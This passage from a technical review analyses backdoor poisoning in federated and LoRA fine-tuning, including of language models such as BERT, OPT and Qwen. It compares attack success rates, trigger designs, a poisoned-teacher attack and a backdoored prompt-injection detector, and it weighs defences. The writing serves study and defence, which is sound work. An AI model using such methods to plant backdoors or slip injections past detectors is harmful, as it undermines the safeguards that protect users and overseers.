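The fitted trigger reached 77.1% to 96.7% on three medical image datasets, and 93.4% and 71.4% on two text datasets. The frozen extractor in the text experiments was BERT, a language model and the only transformer among these studies.

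The simple patterns may have failed because of freezing or because the attack budget was small (one attacker with 1% of the data). In the sketch experiment, a simple pattern also failed at a similar budget but succeeded at a larger one. Arazzi and colleagues did not repeat the attack with a trainable extractor, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

A second comparison is more informative because it raised the poisoning rate to 30%. When the attacker optimised a pattern for the target class but kept it in a corner of the image, ASR was between 7.8% and 32.3%. When the pattern covered the main features, ASR was between 72.1% and 91.1%. The frozen extractor seems to constrain an attacker who can alter only a corner. Optimising the pattern does not remove that constraint unless the attacker can also choose where to put it.

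These rates may not measure only the backdoor's effect, because the trigger covers the image's main features. If an attacker hides the cat in a photograph behind a pattern with the features of a truck, even an unpoisoned model may classify the image as a truck. That would be an evasion attack, which causes misclassification without interfering with training. Arazzi and colleagues give no ASR for an unpoisoned model in their main comparison, so it's unclear how much of the 91.1% depends on the malicious client.

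Several of their other results suggest that it may be a small part:

- On three of the four datasets, ASR hardly changed as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 50%.
- With one attacker among 100 clients, it was at most five points lower than with one among ten.
- When the attacker left after ten epochs, ASR fell by an average of 5% over the next ten.

Arazzi and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the backdoor relies on features in the frozen extractor. But one would also expect it if the trigger needed little poisoning to work. Their interpretation is more doubtful for text, where the attack replaces the most influential words in a passage with words that the pre-trained model associates with the target class. In a film review, that could change the opinion expressed, so that the supposedly wrong label would be correct.

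A less visible version of the trigger partly addresses the objection. When Arazzi and colleagues added a penalty for visible changes, the measured difference from the original CIFAR-10 images fell by almost 80% and ASR was still 82.2%, so the attack does not need to obliterate the object. But small changes can fool unpoisoned models too, so only a test on an unpoisoned model would show whether the attack depends on poisoning. This matters for freezing because an evasion attack needs no malicious client, so restricting what clients may train cannot prevent it.

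Arazzi and colleagues also tried five defences that filter or reweight client updates, and none stopped the attack on every dataset. Four weakened it on traffic signs, although ASR stayed above 50% for larger triggers. The fifth, FoolsGold, strengthened the attack. It reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another because it assumes that colluding attackers behave alike. In these tests the honest clients resembled one another, so FoolsGold reduced their influence and left the attacker's at the maximum. The server also used FoolsGold in the main tests, so the high rates in the table may overstate how well the attack works under plain averaging.

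Changing the backbone's pre-training worked better in some cases. The server softened the training labels by moving part of each label's weight to similar classes, which blurred the class features that the trigger imitates. On house numbers, a slightly stronger setting cut ASR from 61% to 32%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 93%. Even stronger settings lowered accuracy further. Only the party that trains the backbone can apply this defence.

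### Withholding layers from the server

Some federated methods limit sharing without freezing any layers. In personalised federated learning, each client ends up with its own version of the model. Some of these methods let clients keep certain layers private, which means the clients train those layers but never send them to the server.

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, ran 600 experiments with six such methods and four kinds of trigger, on handwritten characters and CIFAR-10. Training ran for 1,000 rounds, and one malicious client among 100 or 200 took part in every tenth round. Under ordinary FedAvg, that client achieved an ASR of 97.5% on ResNet-18 with the strongest trigger, a faint cartoon image blended into the whole picture.

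Methods that shared the whole model gave little or no protection. One of them, pFedMe, looked safer at first, but its ASR rose by 15% when clients trained for six local epochs per round instead of three. Two methods that shared only part of the model did much better:

- **FedRep** shares the feature extractor and keeps each client's head private. It held the blended trigger below 20% and the other three below 10%.
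- **FedBN** shares everything except the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing between other layers. It held all four triggers below 20% on ResNet-18 when clients had different data. When they had similar data, their private layers became alike and the protection on ResNet-18 disappeared.

FedRep gives attackers fewer shared layers to poison, but it shares the layers that head-only training freezes, so its results don't support freezing. Qin and colleagues plotted the features of triggered images and found most of them in a single cluster, so the shared extractor had learned to recognise the trigger. FedRep still protected honest clients because they trained their heads only on their own clean data, and those heads never learned to link the cluster to the attacker's label.

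*FL-PLAS* (2025), a defence for federated learning, splits the model at the same point, with clients uploading the feature extractor and keeping their own classifiers. The table compares these schemes with full fine-tuning and head-only training.

| Scheme | Layers below the head | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | clients train and share them | clients train and share it |
| Head-only training | frozen | clients train and share it |
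| FedRep and FL-PLAS | clients train and share them | clients train it and keep it private |

Head-only training freezes the backbone but shares the head, which maps features to labels. FedRep's success is therefore evidence for keeping heads private, but little evidence about freezing backbones. A designer can't simply combine the two protections, because if the backbone is frozen and every head is private, the clients have nothing left to share.

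A defence by Qin and colleagues that uses private heads offers some indirect support for freezing. After federated training ends, each client replaces the shared head with a randomly initialised one and trains it on local data while the other layers stay frozen. This cut the blended trigger's attack success rate from 76.7% to 13.8% in a small convolutional network and from 97.5% to 47.2% in ResNet-18.

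ResNet-18 heads that honest clients had trained from scratch on clean data still assigned almost half of the triggered images to the target class. Presumably, the poisoned extractor gave those images features like those of the target class, which would lead any competent head to misclassify them. Clients cannot poison a frozen extractor this way, so freezing prevents an attack that private heads only partly prevent.

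In the same experiment, ASR barely changed when clients kept the existing head and continued training it on clean data. It was 97.4% for ResNet-18 and 77.1% for the smaller network afterward. This fits the worked example for a linear head, in which honest training left the trigger weight in place. A backdoor in a shared head on a frozen backbone could be just as persistent, although Perifanis and Pavlidis did not test what happens after the attackers leave.

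### Which layers, and how many?

*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, a 2024 conference paper, describes how a malicious client can find the few layers that carry a backdoor. The client trains a clean copy and a poisoned copy of the model, swaps layers between them, and observes which swaps weaken the backdoor. Poisoning only those layers makes the client's update harder to tell from an honest one.

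Freezing layers outside the critical set would hinder such an attacker very little. Freezing the critical layers should hinder the attacker more, but the attacker could repeat the search among the layers that remain trainable. We can't predict from the original ranking how well that would work, because the ranking was computed on a model with every layer trainable.

A direct test would vary the number of frozen layers and keep the attack the same. Coduri did the first part of this, freezing different shares of the feature extractor and training on clean data for ten epochs.

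| Share of feature-extractor parameters frozen | MobileNetV2 clean accuracy | VGG-16 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| 25% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| 50% | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| 75% | 89.2% | 96.6% |
| 100% | 81.4% | 94.5% |

Coduri measured accuracy at five levels of freezing but tested attacks only at the two extremes, so these results don't show how much protection partial freezing gives. For VGG-16, freezing three quarters of the extractor reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points, which would be worthwhile if it also gave most of the protection. But if training the last quarter is enough to build a trigger detector, partial freezing would protect the model far less than full freezing.

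None of these studies varies the number of frozen transformer blocks under federated poisoning, and the convolutional results are weak evidence of how transformers would behave. Convolutional networks usually merge neighbouring regions as an image passes through them, which can blur a small trigger before it reaches the trainable layers. A standard vision transformer keeps a separate vector for each image patch through every block, so a few trainable blocks at the top might still detect a trigger in one corner.

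## Does LoRA resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning when one party trains the model?

LoRA usually learns a backdoor more slowly than full fine-tuning, so the backdoor may still be weak when training ends. But researchers have planted backdoors through LoRA that worked on every test input. Both findings come from models that a single party trained on all the data, without averaging or honest clients. Most of these models are language transformers, so they also provide some of the evidence about transformers that the convolutional experiments lack.

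### The neural tangent kernel

A theoretical analysis presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025 argues that LoRA's low rank makes a model harder to backdoor. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes a model's output on another. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score on input $x$, and $\nabla f(x)$ the gradient of that score with respect to every trainable parameter. The kernel is the inner product of two inputs' gradients:

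$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

A small gradient descent step on a training example $x'$ moves the parameters along $\nabla f(x')$, which changes the score on another input $x$ in proportion to the learning rate times $K(x, x')$. An attacker wants $K(x, x')$ to be large when $x'$ is a poisoned training example and $x$ is a later input with the same trigger.

Each trainable layer adds its own contribution to the kernel, and one layer is enough to show how LoRA differs. Let a vector $v$ enter a layer with weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's output. In full fine-tuning the gradient for $W$ is $g v^\top$, so the layer contributes

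$$(g \cdot g')\; v^\top I\, v'$$

The primes mark the second input. The identity matrix $I$ has no effect and is there only for comparison.

LoRA freezes $W$ and trains $B$ and $A$ instead. Because $B$ starts at zero, small changes to $A$ have no effect on the output at first, and the gradient for $A$ is zero. The gradient for $B$ is $g (Av)^\top$, which gives a contribution of

$$(g \cdot g')\; v^\top A^\top A\, v'$$

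So $A^\top A$ replaces the identity. At usual settings, $A^\top A - I$ is negative semi-definite, meaning $v^\top (A^\top A - I)\, v \le 0$ for every vector $v$. With equal learning rates, a gradient step on an example at the start of training therefore changes the model's score on that example by no more under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

### Rank 8 in a layer 768 wide

If a layer takes 768 inputs and LoRA has rank 8, $A$ has eight rows of 768 entries. A common initialisation draws each entry at random with mean zero and variance $1/(3 \cdot 768)$, so each row has an expected squared length of $768 \times 1/(3 \cdot 768) = 1/3$. Random rows in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so $A^\top A$ has eight eigenvalues near 1/3 and 760 equal to zero. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line.) Subtracting the identity leaves eight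 eigenvalues near $-2/3$ and 760 at $-1$. None is positive, so the condition holds.

If a trigger points in an arbitrary direction, eight random directions out of 768 capture, on average, 8/768 of its squared length, and $A^\top A$ multiplies that by about 1/3, giving about 1/288. With equal learning rates, plain gradient descent with LoRA would therefore at first build this layer's response to the trigger about 1/288 as fast as in full fine-tuning.

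The same arithmetic applies to the features that the real task needs, so the kernel alone doesn't explain why LoRA would hinder a backdoor more than the task. One explanation is that the model learns the task faster because clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones. With a fixed kernel and squared-error loss, gradient descent learns a fraction $1 - e^{-\kappa t}$ of each pattern by time $t$, where $\kappa$ is that pattern's learning speed. Suppose the task's speed is 20 times the backdoor's, and full fine-tuning stops when it has learned 95% of the backdoor ($\kappa t = 3$). By then it has learned essentially all of the task ($\kappa t = 60$). If LoRA slows both by a factor of ten, it learns 99.8% of the task in the same time but only 26% of the backdoor. With ten times as much training, LoRA would also learn 95% of the backdoor.

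### What the theory leaves out

The ICML analysis assumes an infinitely wide network, where the kernel stays fixed during training. In a real network, $A$ begins to change as soon as $B$ is no longer zero. In the earlier rank-1 example, $A$ pointed straight at the trigger, and LoRA amplified the trigger as much as full fine-tuning did. A random $A$ will almost never start out pointing that way, but training on poisoned examples can turn it toward the trigger. The theory therefore describes the start of training better than the later stages of a long run.

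Equal learning rates are another questionable assumption, since practitioners often train LoRA at a much higher rate. The change in the score depends on the learning rate times the kernel, so with a rate ten times higher, an eigenvalue of 1/3 has the effect of 3.3, compared with 1 for full fine-tuning. LoRA would then learn faster along its eight directions, although it would still learn nothing at first along the other 760. Many implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant. A constant of 2 multiplies the kernel by four, which raises the eight eigenvalues to about 4/3 and breaks the condition even at equal learning rates.

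In federated learning the server sends $A$ to every client, so a malicious client could use it to search for a trigger along those eight directions. In the example, a trigger entirely along one of them raises the factor from 1/288 to about 1/3.

The condition also covers only an example's effect on itself. If two different inputs enter the layer as perpendicular vectors, the layer contributes nothing to their kernel in full fine-tuning. LoRA reduces each vector to eight numbers, and two random vectors of eight numbers are rarely exactly perpendicular. Training on one input can then affect another that it would not have affected in full fine-tuning. This may help explain why the ICML analysis reaches the opposite conclusion for untargeted poisoning, finding LoRA more vulnerable than full fine-tuning. In untargeted poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data to lower overall accuracy.

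### Small differences in the ICML experiments

LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning in the experiments that accompany the theory. The researchers measured how often BERT-large still gave the correct label when the trigger was present, so higher is better for the defender. Accuracy was 89.14% for LoRA and 82.91% for full fine-tuning under an attack with several triggers, and 85.51% for LoRA and 75.34% for full fine-tuning under an attack that used a writing style as the trigger. The methods were nearly equal under two other attacks.

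When the researchers poisoned 2% of the data for LLaMA-3.2-3B, a larger language model, LoRA had a lower ASR than full fine-tuning in all three comparisons: 84.85% against 90.91%, 88.89% against 92.93%, and 84.85% against 86.87%. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 99, and no smaller test set would produce 92.93%. If there were 99 test prompts, as these figures suggest, the gaps are six, four and two answers. Even the largest gap is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples.

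The LoRA and full fine-tuning runs also used different learning rates, so low rank may not be the cause of the gaps. A backdoor that works on 85% of triggered prompts is still a serious problem.

### Backdoors that LoRA failed to learn

In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) found much larger differences. They fine-tuned OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, to classify film reviews, customer reviews and news stories. In the main experiments, the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already had the target label. This "clean-label" attack leaves every label correct, which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot. It also makes the backdoor harder to learn, because the model can classify the poisoned examples correctly without using the trigger.

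The results for film reviews, with LoRA at rank 8, were:

| Trigger | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA | Clean accuracy, full fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string "mn" | 99.23% | 15.51% | 94.07% | 95.00% |
| "I watched this 3D movie" | 99.78% | 78.22% | 92.86% | 95.00% |
| A particular sentence structure | 99.01% | 81.08% | 93.96% | 95.72% |
| A particular prompt | 99.89% | 37.84% | 93.68% | 94.07% |

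LoRA did slightly better on the real task in every row, so its low ASR did not mean that training had failed altogether. With "mn" as the trigger, full fine-tuning approached 100% ASR with more than 250 poisoned reviews, while LoRA reached only 54.57% even with 1,500, over a fifth of the training set. Other methods that train few parameters also had low ASR. With the prompt trigger, prompt tuning had an ASR of 39.93%, slightly above LoRA's 37.84%, and P-tuning, a related method, had 13.64%.

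The clean-label design accounts for only part of this. When the attacker also changed the labels, LoRA's ASR was between 61% and 89% on the three datasets, compared with at least 98.6% for full fine-tuning.

LoRA's ASR also varied by model. With the "mn" trigger on film reviews, it was about 32% for both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and 64.58% for LLaMA-8B. In a separate set of experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the ASR for LLaMA-8B was 9.46% with apparently the same trigger, task and method. The number of poisoned examples may have differed, but any single LoRA figure is a weak basis for comparison when results vary this much.

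### Too little capacity, or too little training?

Zhao and colleagues attribute LoRA's resistance to its small number of trainable parameters, which they say prevents the model from linking the trigger to the target label. They show that ASR for the "mn" trigger rose from 15.51% to 74.92% as a higher rank raised LoRA's share of trainable parameters from 0.12% to 3.68%. But a higher rank can also make LoRA learn faster, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. In the worked example, the average factor of 1/288 grows in proportion to the rank, unless the implementation scales $BA$ down to compensate.

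Their own attack is a better test. The attacker first plants the backdoor in a small model, BERT, by full fine-tuning. The poisoned BERT then acts as a teacher while LoRA trains the large model on poisoned data. Two terms added to the usual loss on the labels push the large model to match the teacher's class scores and final internal features.

With the teacher, ASR for "mn" on OPT rose from 15.51% to 94.94%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.00% to 93.47%. Averaged over four language models, ASR rose from 35.91% to 94.39%. LoRA still had rank 8, so it already had enough capacity for the backdoor but had not learned it through ordinary training.

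Removing parts of the attack suggests what was missing. Matching the teacher's features alone left ASR at 14.08%, no better than ordinary training, while matching its class scores alone raised it to 72.28%. In a clean-label attack, a "negative" label carries no information about the trigger because the review is negative anyway, but the teacher's scores probably do, since a poisoned teacher should be more confident when the trigger is present. The large model still had to be trained on triggered examples. When its training data were clean, a poisoned teacher produced an ASR of only about 2% on LLaMA-13B.

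This attack requires the attacker to control the training procedure as well as the data, as a malicious client in a federation does in its own local training.

### Learning the task first and the trigger later

In 2022, Zhu, Qin and colleagues had already tried to use slow learning as a defence, in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained RoBERTa-base, a language model, on poisoned data and found that it learned in two stages. In the first, which they call moderate fitting, it learned the real task but little of the backdoor, and in the second it learned both. A defender who stops training in the first stage gets a useful model with only a weak backdoor.

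Ordinary LoRA and adapters did not keep the model in that first stage, and Zhu and colleagues report that neither defended well against backdoors at normal settings. They attribute this to LoRA limiting the rank of each layer's correction separately, which still leaves the layers together with enough capacity to learn a trigger.

They therefore added a single bottleneck for the whole model. A small trainable network generates every LoRA or adapter weight from a few numbers, or in some runs from one. With adapters and a rare-word trigger on film reviews, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

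Zhu and colleagues' design does not obviously reduce capacity, although they say it does. The last layer of the small network has a separate trainable weight for every LoRA weight it generates, so it can produce any combination of LoRA weights even when the bottleneck is a single number. With a narrow bottleneck, fewer numbers contribute to each generated weight, so a training step of the same size changes that weight less. The defence may therefore work by slowing training.

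Their other two defences are consistent with this interpretation, since they have much the same effect with every parameter trainable. The table shows results on film reviews when the trigger was an inserted sentence.

| Training | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 10 epochs, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99.89% | 94.89% |
| Same, 2 epochs | 86.95% | 93.03% |
| Same, 1 epoch | 35.20% | 90.77% |
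| Full fine-tuning, 10 epochs, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 60.75% | 91.60% |
| LoRA with a global bottleneck of 32, 10 epochs | 100.00% | 94.56% |
| Same, bottleneck of 4 | 98.36% | 93.96% |
| Same, bottleneck of 1 | 42.21% | 92.81% |

One epoch of full fine-tuning left a weaker backdoor than ten epochs of LoRA with the tightest bottleneck, though it also reduced accuracy more. Freezing most parameters is evidently not necessary for this kind of protection. Comparing the table with the adapter result also shows that protection depends heavily on the trigger. A bottleneck of 4 nearly eliminated the rare-word backdoor but barely affected the inserted-sentence backdoor.

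Triggers that rewrite the whole text were harder still to suppress. With the bottleneck at 1 and 10% of the data poisoned, ASR was 11.62% for rare-word triggers and 42.11% for sentence-structure triggers. Poisoning 20% of the data raised ASR for sentence-structure triggers to 65.90%. Rewriting a sentence can also obscure its meaning, so some of these errors may be unrelated to a backdoor.

Another drawback of slow training is that the model has more trouble learning any rare pattern, including legitimate ones. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news stories, all correctly labelled, and trained one model on both tasks. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.56% to 92.20% on the reviews and from 95.42% to 71.21% on the news stories. In a federation, the model could similarly be less accurate for honest clients with unusual data.

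The order of learning also varies. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier work on image models found the reverse, with the loss on poisoned examples falling much faster than the loss on clean ones. They point out that those models were not pre-trained and used higher learning rates. A pre-trained model already has features for the real task, which may be why it learns that task first. Even so, when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained image model, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate stopped a backdoor whose trigger was blended into the whole picture.

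### How much poison does a LoRA adapter need?

Lelle's experiments, published in May 2026, show that an attacker can backdoor an ordinary LoRA set-up with little poisoned data. Lelle used rank-16 LoRA to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a language model's instructions. The attacker copied some of the injections in the training set, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a reference to an internet standards document) in front of each copy, and labelled the copies as harmless.

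With ten poisoned copies added to 546 clean examples, ASR was 1.7%, the same as with none. With 25 it was 100%, and clean accuracy was unchanged at 95.7%. Lelle repeated the runs between these points with three random seeds each:

| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
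| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

Lelle puts the minimum for a reliable attack at 4.2% of the training set. That figure matches 23 poisoned examples for 546 clean ones, but the paper's summary gives it for 25 poisoned examples, which would be 4.6%.

Results varied most between seeds at around 20 to 22 examples, where one run could produce a strong backdoor and another a much weaker one. Lelle concludes that some injections were more effective than others. But each seed also determined LoRA's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the choice of examples may not be the main cause. In the kernel analysis, a random $A$ passes some triggers through better than others, so the starting weights could also matter. A single run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence about whether LoRA resists an attack.

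The threshold for LoRA varied with the model, the random seed and the trigger phrase. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, five poisoned examples, less than 1% of the data, gave an ASR of 58%, and 15 produced a fully effective backdoor. On a small Llama model, 25 examples produced a strong backdoor with two seeds but an ASR of only 30% with a third. A different trigger phrase, made of common words, reached a mean ASR of 79.4% on the smaller Qwen model with 25 examples.

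Phrases similar to the exact trigger also activated these backdoors. After training with 50 poisoned examples, the smaller Qwen model let through 96% of injections that cited other RFCs and section numbers, but only 17% of those that cited other technical standards in the same format. It had apparently learned to respond to the token "RFC", which the pre-trained model already represents.

Lelle did not run the attack with full fine-tuning. The experiments show that LoRA can learn a backdoor from little data, but full fine-tuning might have needed even less.

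### Why the results differ

The "mn" attack on OPT and Lelle's attack with 25 poisoned examples had very different results, even though the models were similar in size.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 16 |
| Learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Poisoned share of training data | 14% | 4.4% |
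| Labels of poisoned examples | already correct | changed by the attacker |
| Trigger | "mn" | "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" |
| ASR | 15.51% | 100% |

The amount of poison cannot explain the gap, because the weaker backdoor had over three times the share of poisoned data. The learning rate probably explains much of it. Zhao and colleagues give only one rate for their experiments, $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Zhu and colleagues used that rate for some of their full fine-tuning, but trained LoRA with their bottleneck at $3 \times 10^{-4}$, 15 times as high. If the LoRA runs on OPT used a rate better suited to full fine-tuning, training may have ended after the model learned the task but before it learned the trigger. The high clean accuracy of those runs is consistent with this. No one has repeated the OPT attack at a higher LoRA learning rate, so this explanation remains an inference.

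Training length should matter for the same reason. Lelle trained the models for 200 steps of 16 examples, or between five and six passes through the data. At the higher learning rate, this was enough for a fully effective backdoor.

Using a lower rank reduced attack success when poisoned data were scarce. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle measured a mean ASR of 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. But the teacher experiment shows that an attacker can plant a strong backdoor even at rank 8 by improving the training signal.

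Where LoRA is attached may matter as much as its rank. Lelle trained corrections in both the attention and feed-forward parts of each block, then overwrote selected internal values to see which ones the backdoor depended on. Interfering with the last feed-forward matrix in the middle and later blocks cut the trigger's success from 73.3% to 3.3%, whereas interfering with the attention value matrix made little difference. In their federated experiments, Vuillod and colleagues attach LoRA only to the query and value matrices, so training leaves the feed-forward matrices unchanged. Lelle's test doesn't show whether a backdoor could still form under that restriction, because it examined a backdoor that had already formed with corrections in both parts.

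A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, use the same triggers and poisoned data, and train until ASR stopped rising. None of these experiments does all of that. The poisoned teacher and the shortened full fine-tuning runs come closest to isolating a cause, and they suggest that learning speed matters more than capacity. Similarly, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* attributes LoRA's failure to remove backdoors already in the pre-trained weights mainly to weak, poorly aligned updates, and only secondarily to low rank.

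Slow learning is a fragile defence in federated training. The server can set the rank and the number of rounds, but a malicious client can raise its own learning rate, train for extra epochs or use a poisoned teacher before it uploads its update.

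## In federated training, does LoRA slow a backdoor down or make it last longer?

LoRA can slow a backdoor down or make it last longer, depending on how long the malicious clients take part. A very low rank delays the backdoor, so attackers who leave early leave a weak one behind. But at that rank honest clients also change the model more slowly, and a backdoor that the attackers had time to finish can last several times longer than with full fine-tuning. Most of the evidence comes from Vuillod and colleagues, who made the most direct comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning in federated training.

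### A federation with five attackers

Vuillod and colleagues fine-tuned their vision transformer on EuroSat, which has 27,000 satellite images in ten classes of land use and land cover. They divided 90% of the images among 100 clients, an average of about 240 each. In each of 1,500 rounds, ten selected clients made two passes through their data. One version trained every parameter, while the others used LoRA at ranks 32, 8 and 2. All of them reached about 97% clean accuracy, with or without an attack.

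The five malicious clients poisoned a quarter of their images and left when the attack window closed. The researchers compared four attacks:

- The baseline attack is ordinary data poisoning with the red square.
- The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the square into four parts, and each attacker paints one part at a time, although the test images carry the whole square.
- Neurotoxin leaves alone the 5% of parameters that the last global update changed most, so the backdoor goes into parameters that honest clients are less likely to overwrite.
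- A3FL starts from a grey square and optimises its pixels in every round, partly against a copy of the model trained to resist the trigger.

The learning rate and clipping may affect the comparison. The researchers report a single learning rate, 0.002, so LoRA may look slower than it would at a rate chosen for it. They also clip every update to the same length, which may restrain some versions more than others, because a change of a given length in $A$ and $B$ alters a layer less than a change of the same length in $W$.

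### How long does LoRA delay a backdoor?

The table shows how many rounds each version needed to reach 95% on each measure.

| Measure | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no attack | 6 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Clean accuracy, baseline attack | 7 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| ASR, baseline | 29 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| ASR, DBA | 33 | 35 | 31 | 51 |
| ASR, Neurotoxin | 30 | 31 | 34 | 52 |
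| ASR, A3FL | 26 | 18 | 26 | 28 |

Rank-32 LoRA trains about 72 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, yet it delayed the baseline backdoor by only one round. Rank 8 trains about 280 times fewer and delayed it by three rounds. These delays may be due to chance, because the server draws clients at random. Over 29 rounds, it draws a malicious client 14 or 15 times on average, with a standard deviation of between three and four. Vuillod and colleagues report one figure per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

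Only rank 2 clearly slowed the baseline attack, from 29 rounds to 53, but it also slowed learning of the real task, from 7 rounds to 12. The backdoor took about four times as long as the real task in both cases, so the low rank seems to have slowed training in general.

The kernel analysis in the previous section might lead one to expect a much longer delay, since it gave rank-8 LoRA a very slow start. That calculation assumed a random $A$ and a $B$ of zero. PiSSA, the initialisation used here, takes both from the pre-trained matrix:

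$$B = U_r S_r^{1/2}, \qquad A = S_r^{1/2} V_r^\top$$

$S_r$ holds the $r$ largest singular values of $W$, the factors by which $W$ stretches its main directions, and $U_r$ and $V_r$ hold those directions. So $A^\top A = V_r S_r V_r^\top$, whose nonzero eigenvalues are the same singular values. If any of them exceeds 1, the condition that made LoRA slower no longer holds. $B$ is also no longer zero, so $A$ starts learning immediately. This may help explain why rank 32 kept pace with full fine-tuning, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers reached the same conclusions with the standard initialisation.

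Attackers could also remove most of the delay at rank 2. A3FL needed 28 rounds at rank 2 and 26 in full fine-tuning. When baseline attackers poisoned all their images instead of a quarter, they needed 33 rounds at rank 2 and 29 in full fine-tuning. Poisoning half did not help, and the backdoor took 56 rounds. A rank-2 correction therefore has enough capacity for this backdoor, and a better trigger or a stronger training signal can speed up learning.

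If a server needs only a short training run, stopping early would protect it better than choosing a low rank. Under the baseline attack, the attack success rate (ASR) did not start to rise until about round 15, and by then even the rank-2 model had reached 95% clean accuracy. This matches the moderate-fitting pattern from single-party training, in which a model learns the main task before the backdoor. Early stopping is less useful in a federation that keeps training on new data, such as one that predicts what phone users will type.

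### When attackers leave after 30 rounds

With a 30-round attack window, lower ranks did protect the model. The baseline attack ended with an ASR of 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2. The differences in how long the backdoor lasted were much larger. A3FL's backdoor stayed above 60% until round 400 at rank 32, but only until round 90 at rank 8. At rank 32, A3FL reached 95% by round 18 and had 12 more rounds to strengthen the backdoor, whereas at rank 8 it took 26 rounds to reach 95% and had only four left.

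Full fine-tuning did not fit this pattern, and its backdoor lifespans varied widely between attacks. To test whether small differences in final ASR could produce such large differences in lifespan, Vuillod and colleagues ran the baseline attack on the fully fine-tuned model with windows of 40, 70 and 100 rounds. Final ASR was 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%, but the lifespan was more than three times as long with the 100-round window as with the 40-round window. Part of the increase arises because lifespan is counted from the start of training and the longer attack ended 60 rounds later. The rest suggests that a backdoor keeps getting stronger after ASR has almost stopped rising.

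The worked example for a linear head shows how that can happen. An image with a clean margin of $-6$ flips once the trigger weight passes 12. Raising the weight to 24 leaves that image's ASR unchanged, but honest training must then halve the weight before the model classifies the image correctly again. A test with a short window therefore compares a half-finished backdoor at a low rank with a more complete one at a high rank, and the researchers conclude that it cannot show how rank itself affects persistence.

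A higher peak ASR does not guarantee a more durable backdoor either. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), another study of federated backdoors, continuous poisoning reached a mean peak ASR of 77.1% under FedAvg, compared with 56.7% for sparse poisoning, but the sparse attacks left more durable backdoors. Peak ASR is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model after the attackers leave.

### When attackers stay for 200 rounds

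Extending the window to 200 rounds reversed the order of the ranks. The table gives the last round at which ASR was above 60% under the baseline attack.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | Share of their data poisoned | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSat | 5 | 25% | 330 | 767 | 960 | over 1,500 |
| EuroSat | 5 | 50% | 367 | 756 | 886 | 1,166 |
| EuroSat | 5 | 100% | 374 | 751 | 909 | over 1,500 |
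| EuroSat | 2 | 25% | 369 | 577 | 587 | 589 |
| EuroSat | 10 | 25% | 363 | 812 | 982 | 1,254 |
| GTSRB | 5 | 25% | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 25% | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |

In the main EuroSat experiment, the backdoor lasted 130 rounds after the attack ended with full fine-tuning, 567 with LoRA at rank 32 and 760 at rank 8. At rank 2, it was still above 60% when training ended, 1,300 rounds after the attackers had left.

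The order is the same in every row, which is good evidence that a lower rank prolongs a well-planted backdoor. The exact lifespans are less reliable. At rank 2, for example, poisoning half of the attackers' data instead of a quarter shortened the lifespan by more than 300 rounds, yet poisoning all of it brought the lifespan back above 1,500. Chance could produce such swings, because a small difference in ASR changes the lifespan a lot when ASR is falling slowly. If ASR falls steadily from 99% to 60% over 1,000 rounds, a run that is five points lower reaches 60% about 130 rounds sooner, compared with only 17 rounds sooner if the same fall takes 130 rounds.

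With two attackers, rank made almost no difference to how long the LoRA models kept the backdoor. The attackers needed 186 rounds to bring the rank-2 model to 95% ASR, which left only 14 rounds to strengthen the backdoor, while at rank 32 they needed 88 rounds. The backdoor probably faded more slowly in the rank-2 model but was weaker to begin with, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. All three LoRA models still kept the backdoor over 200 rounds longer than the fully fine-tuned model did.

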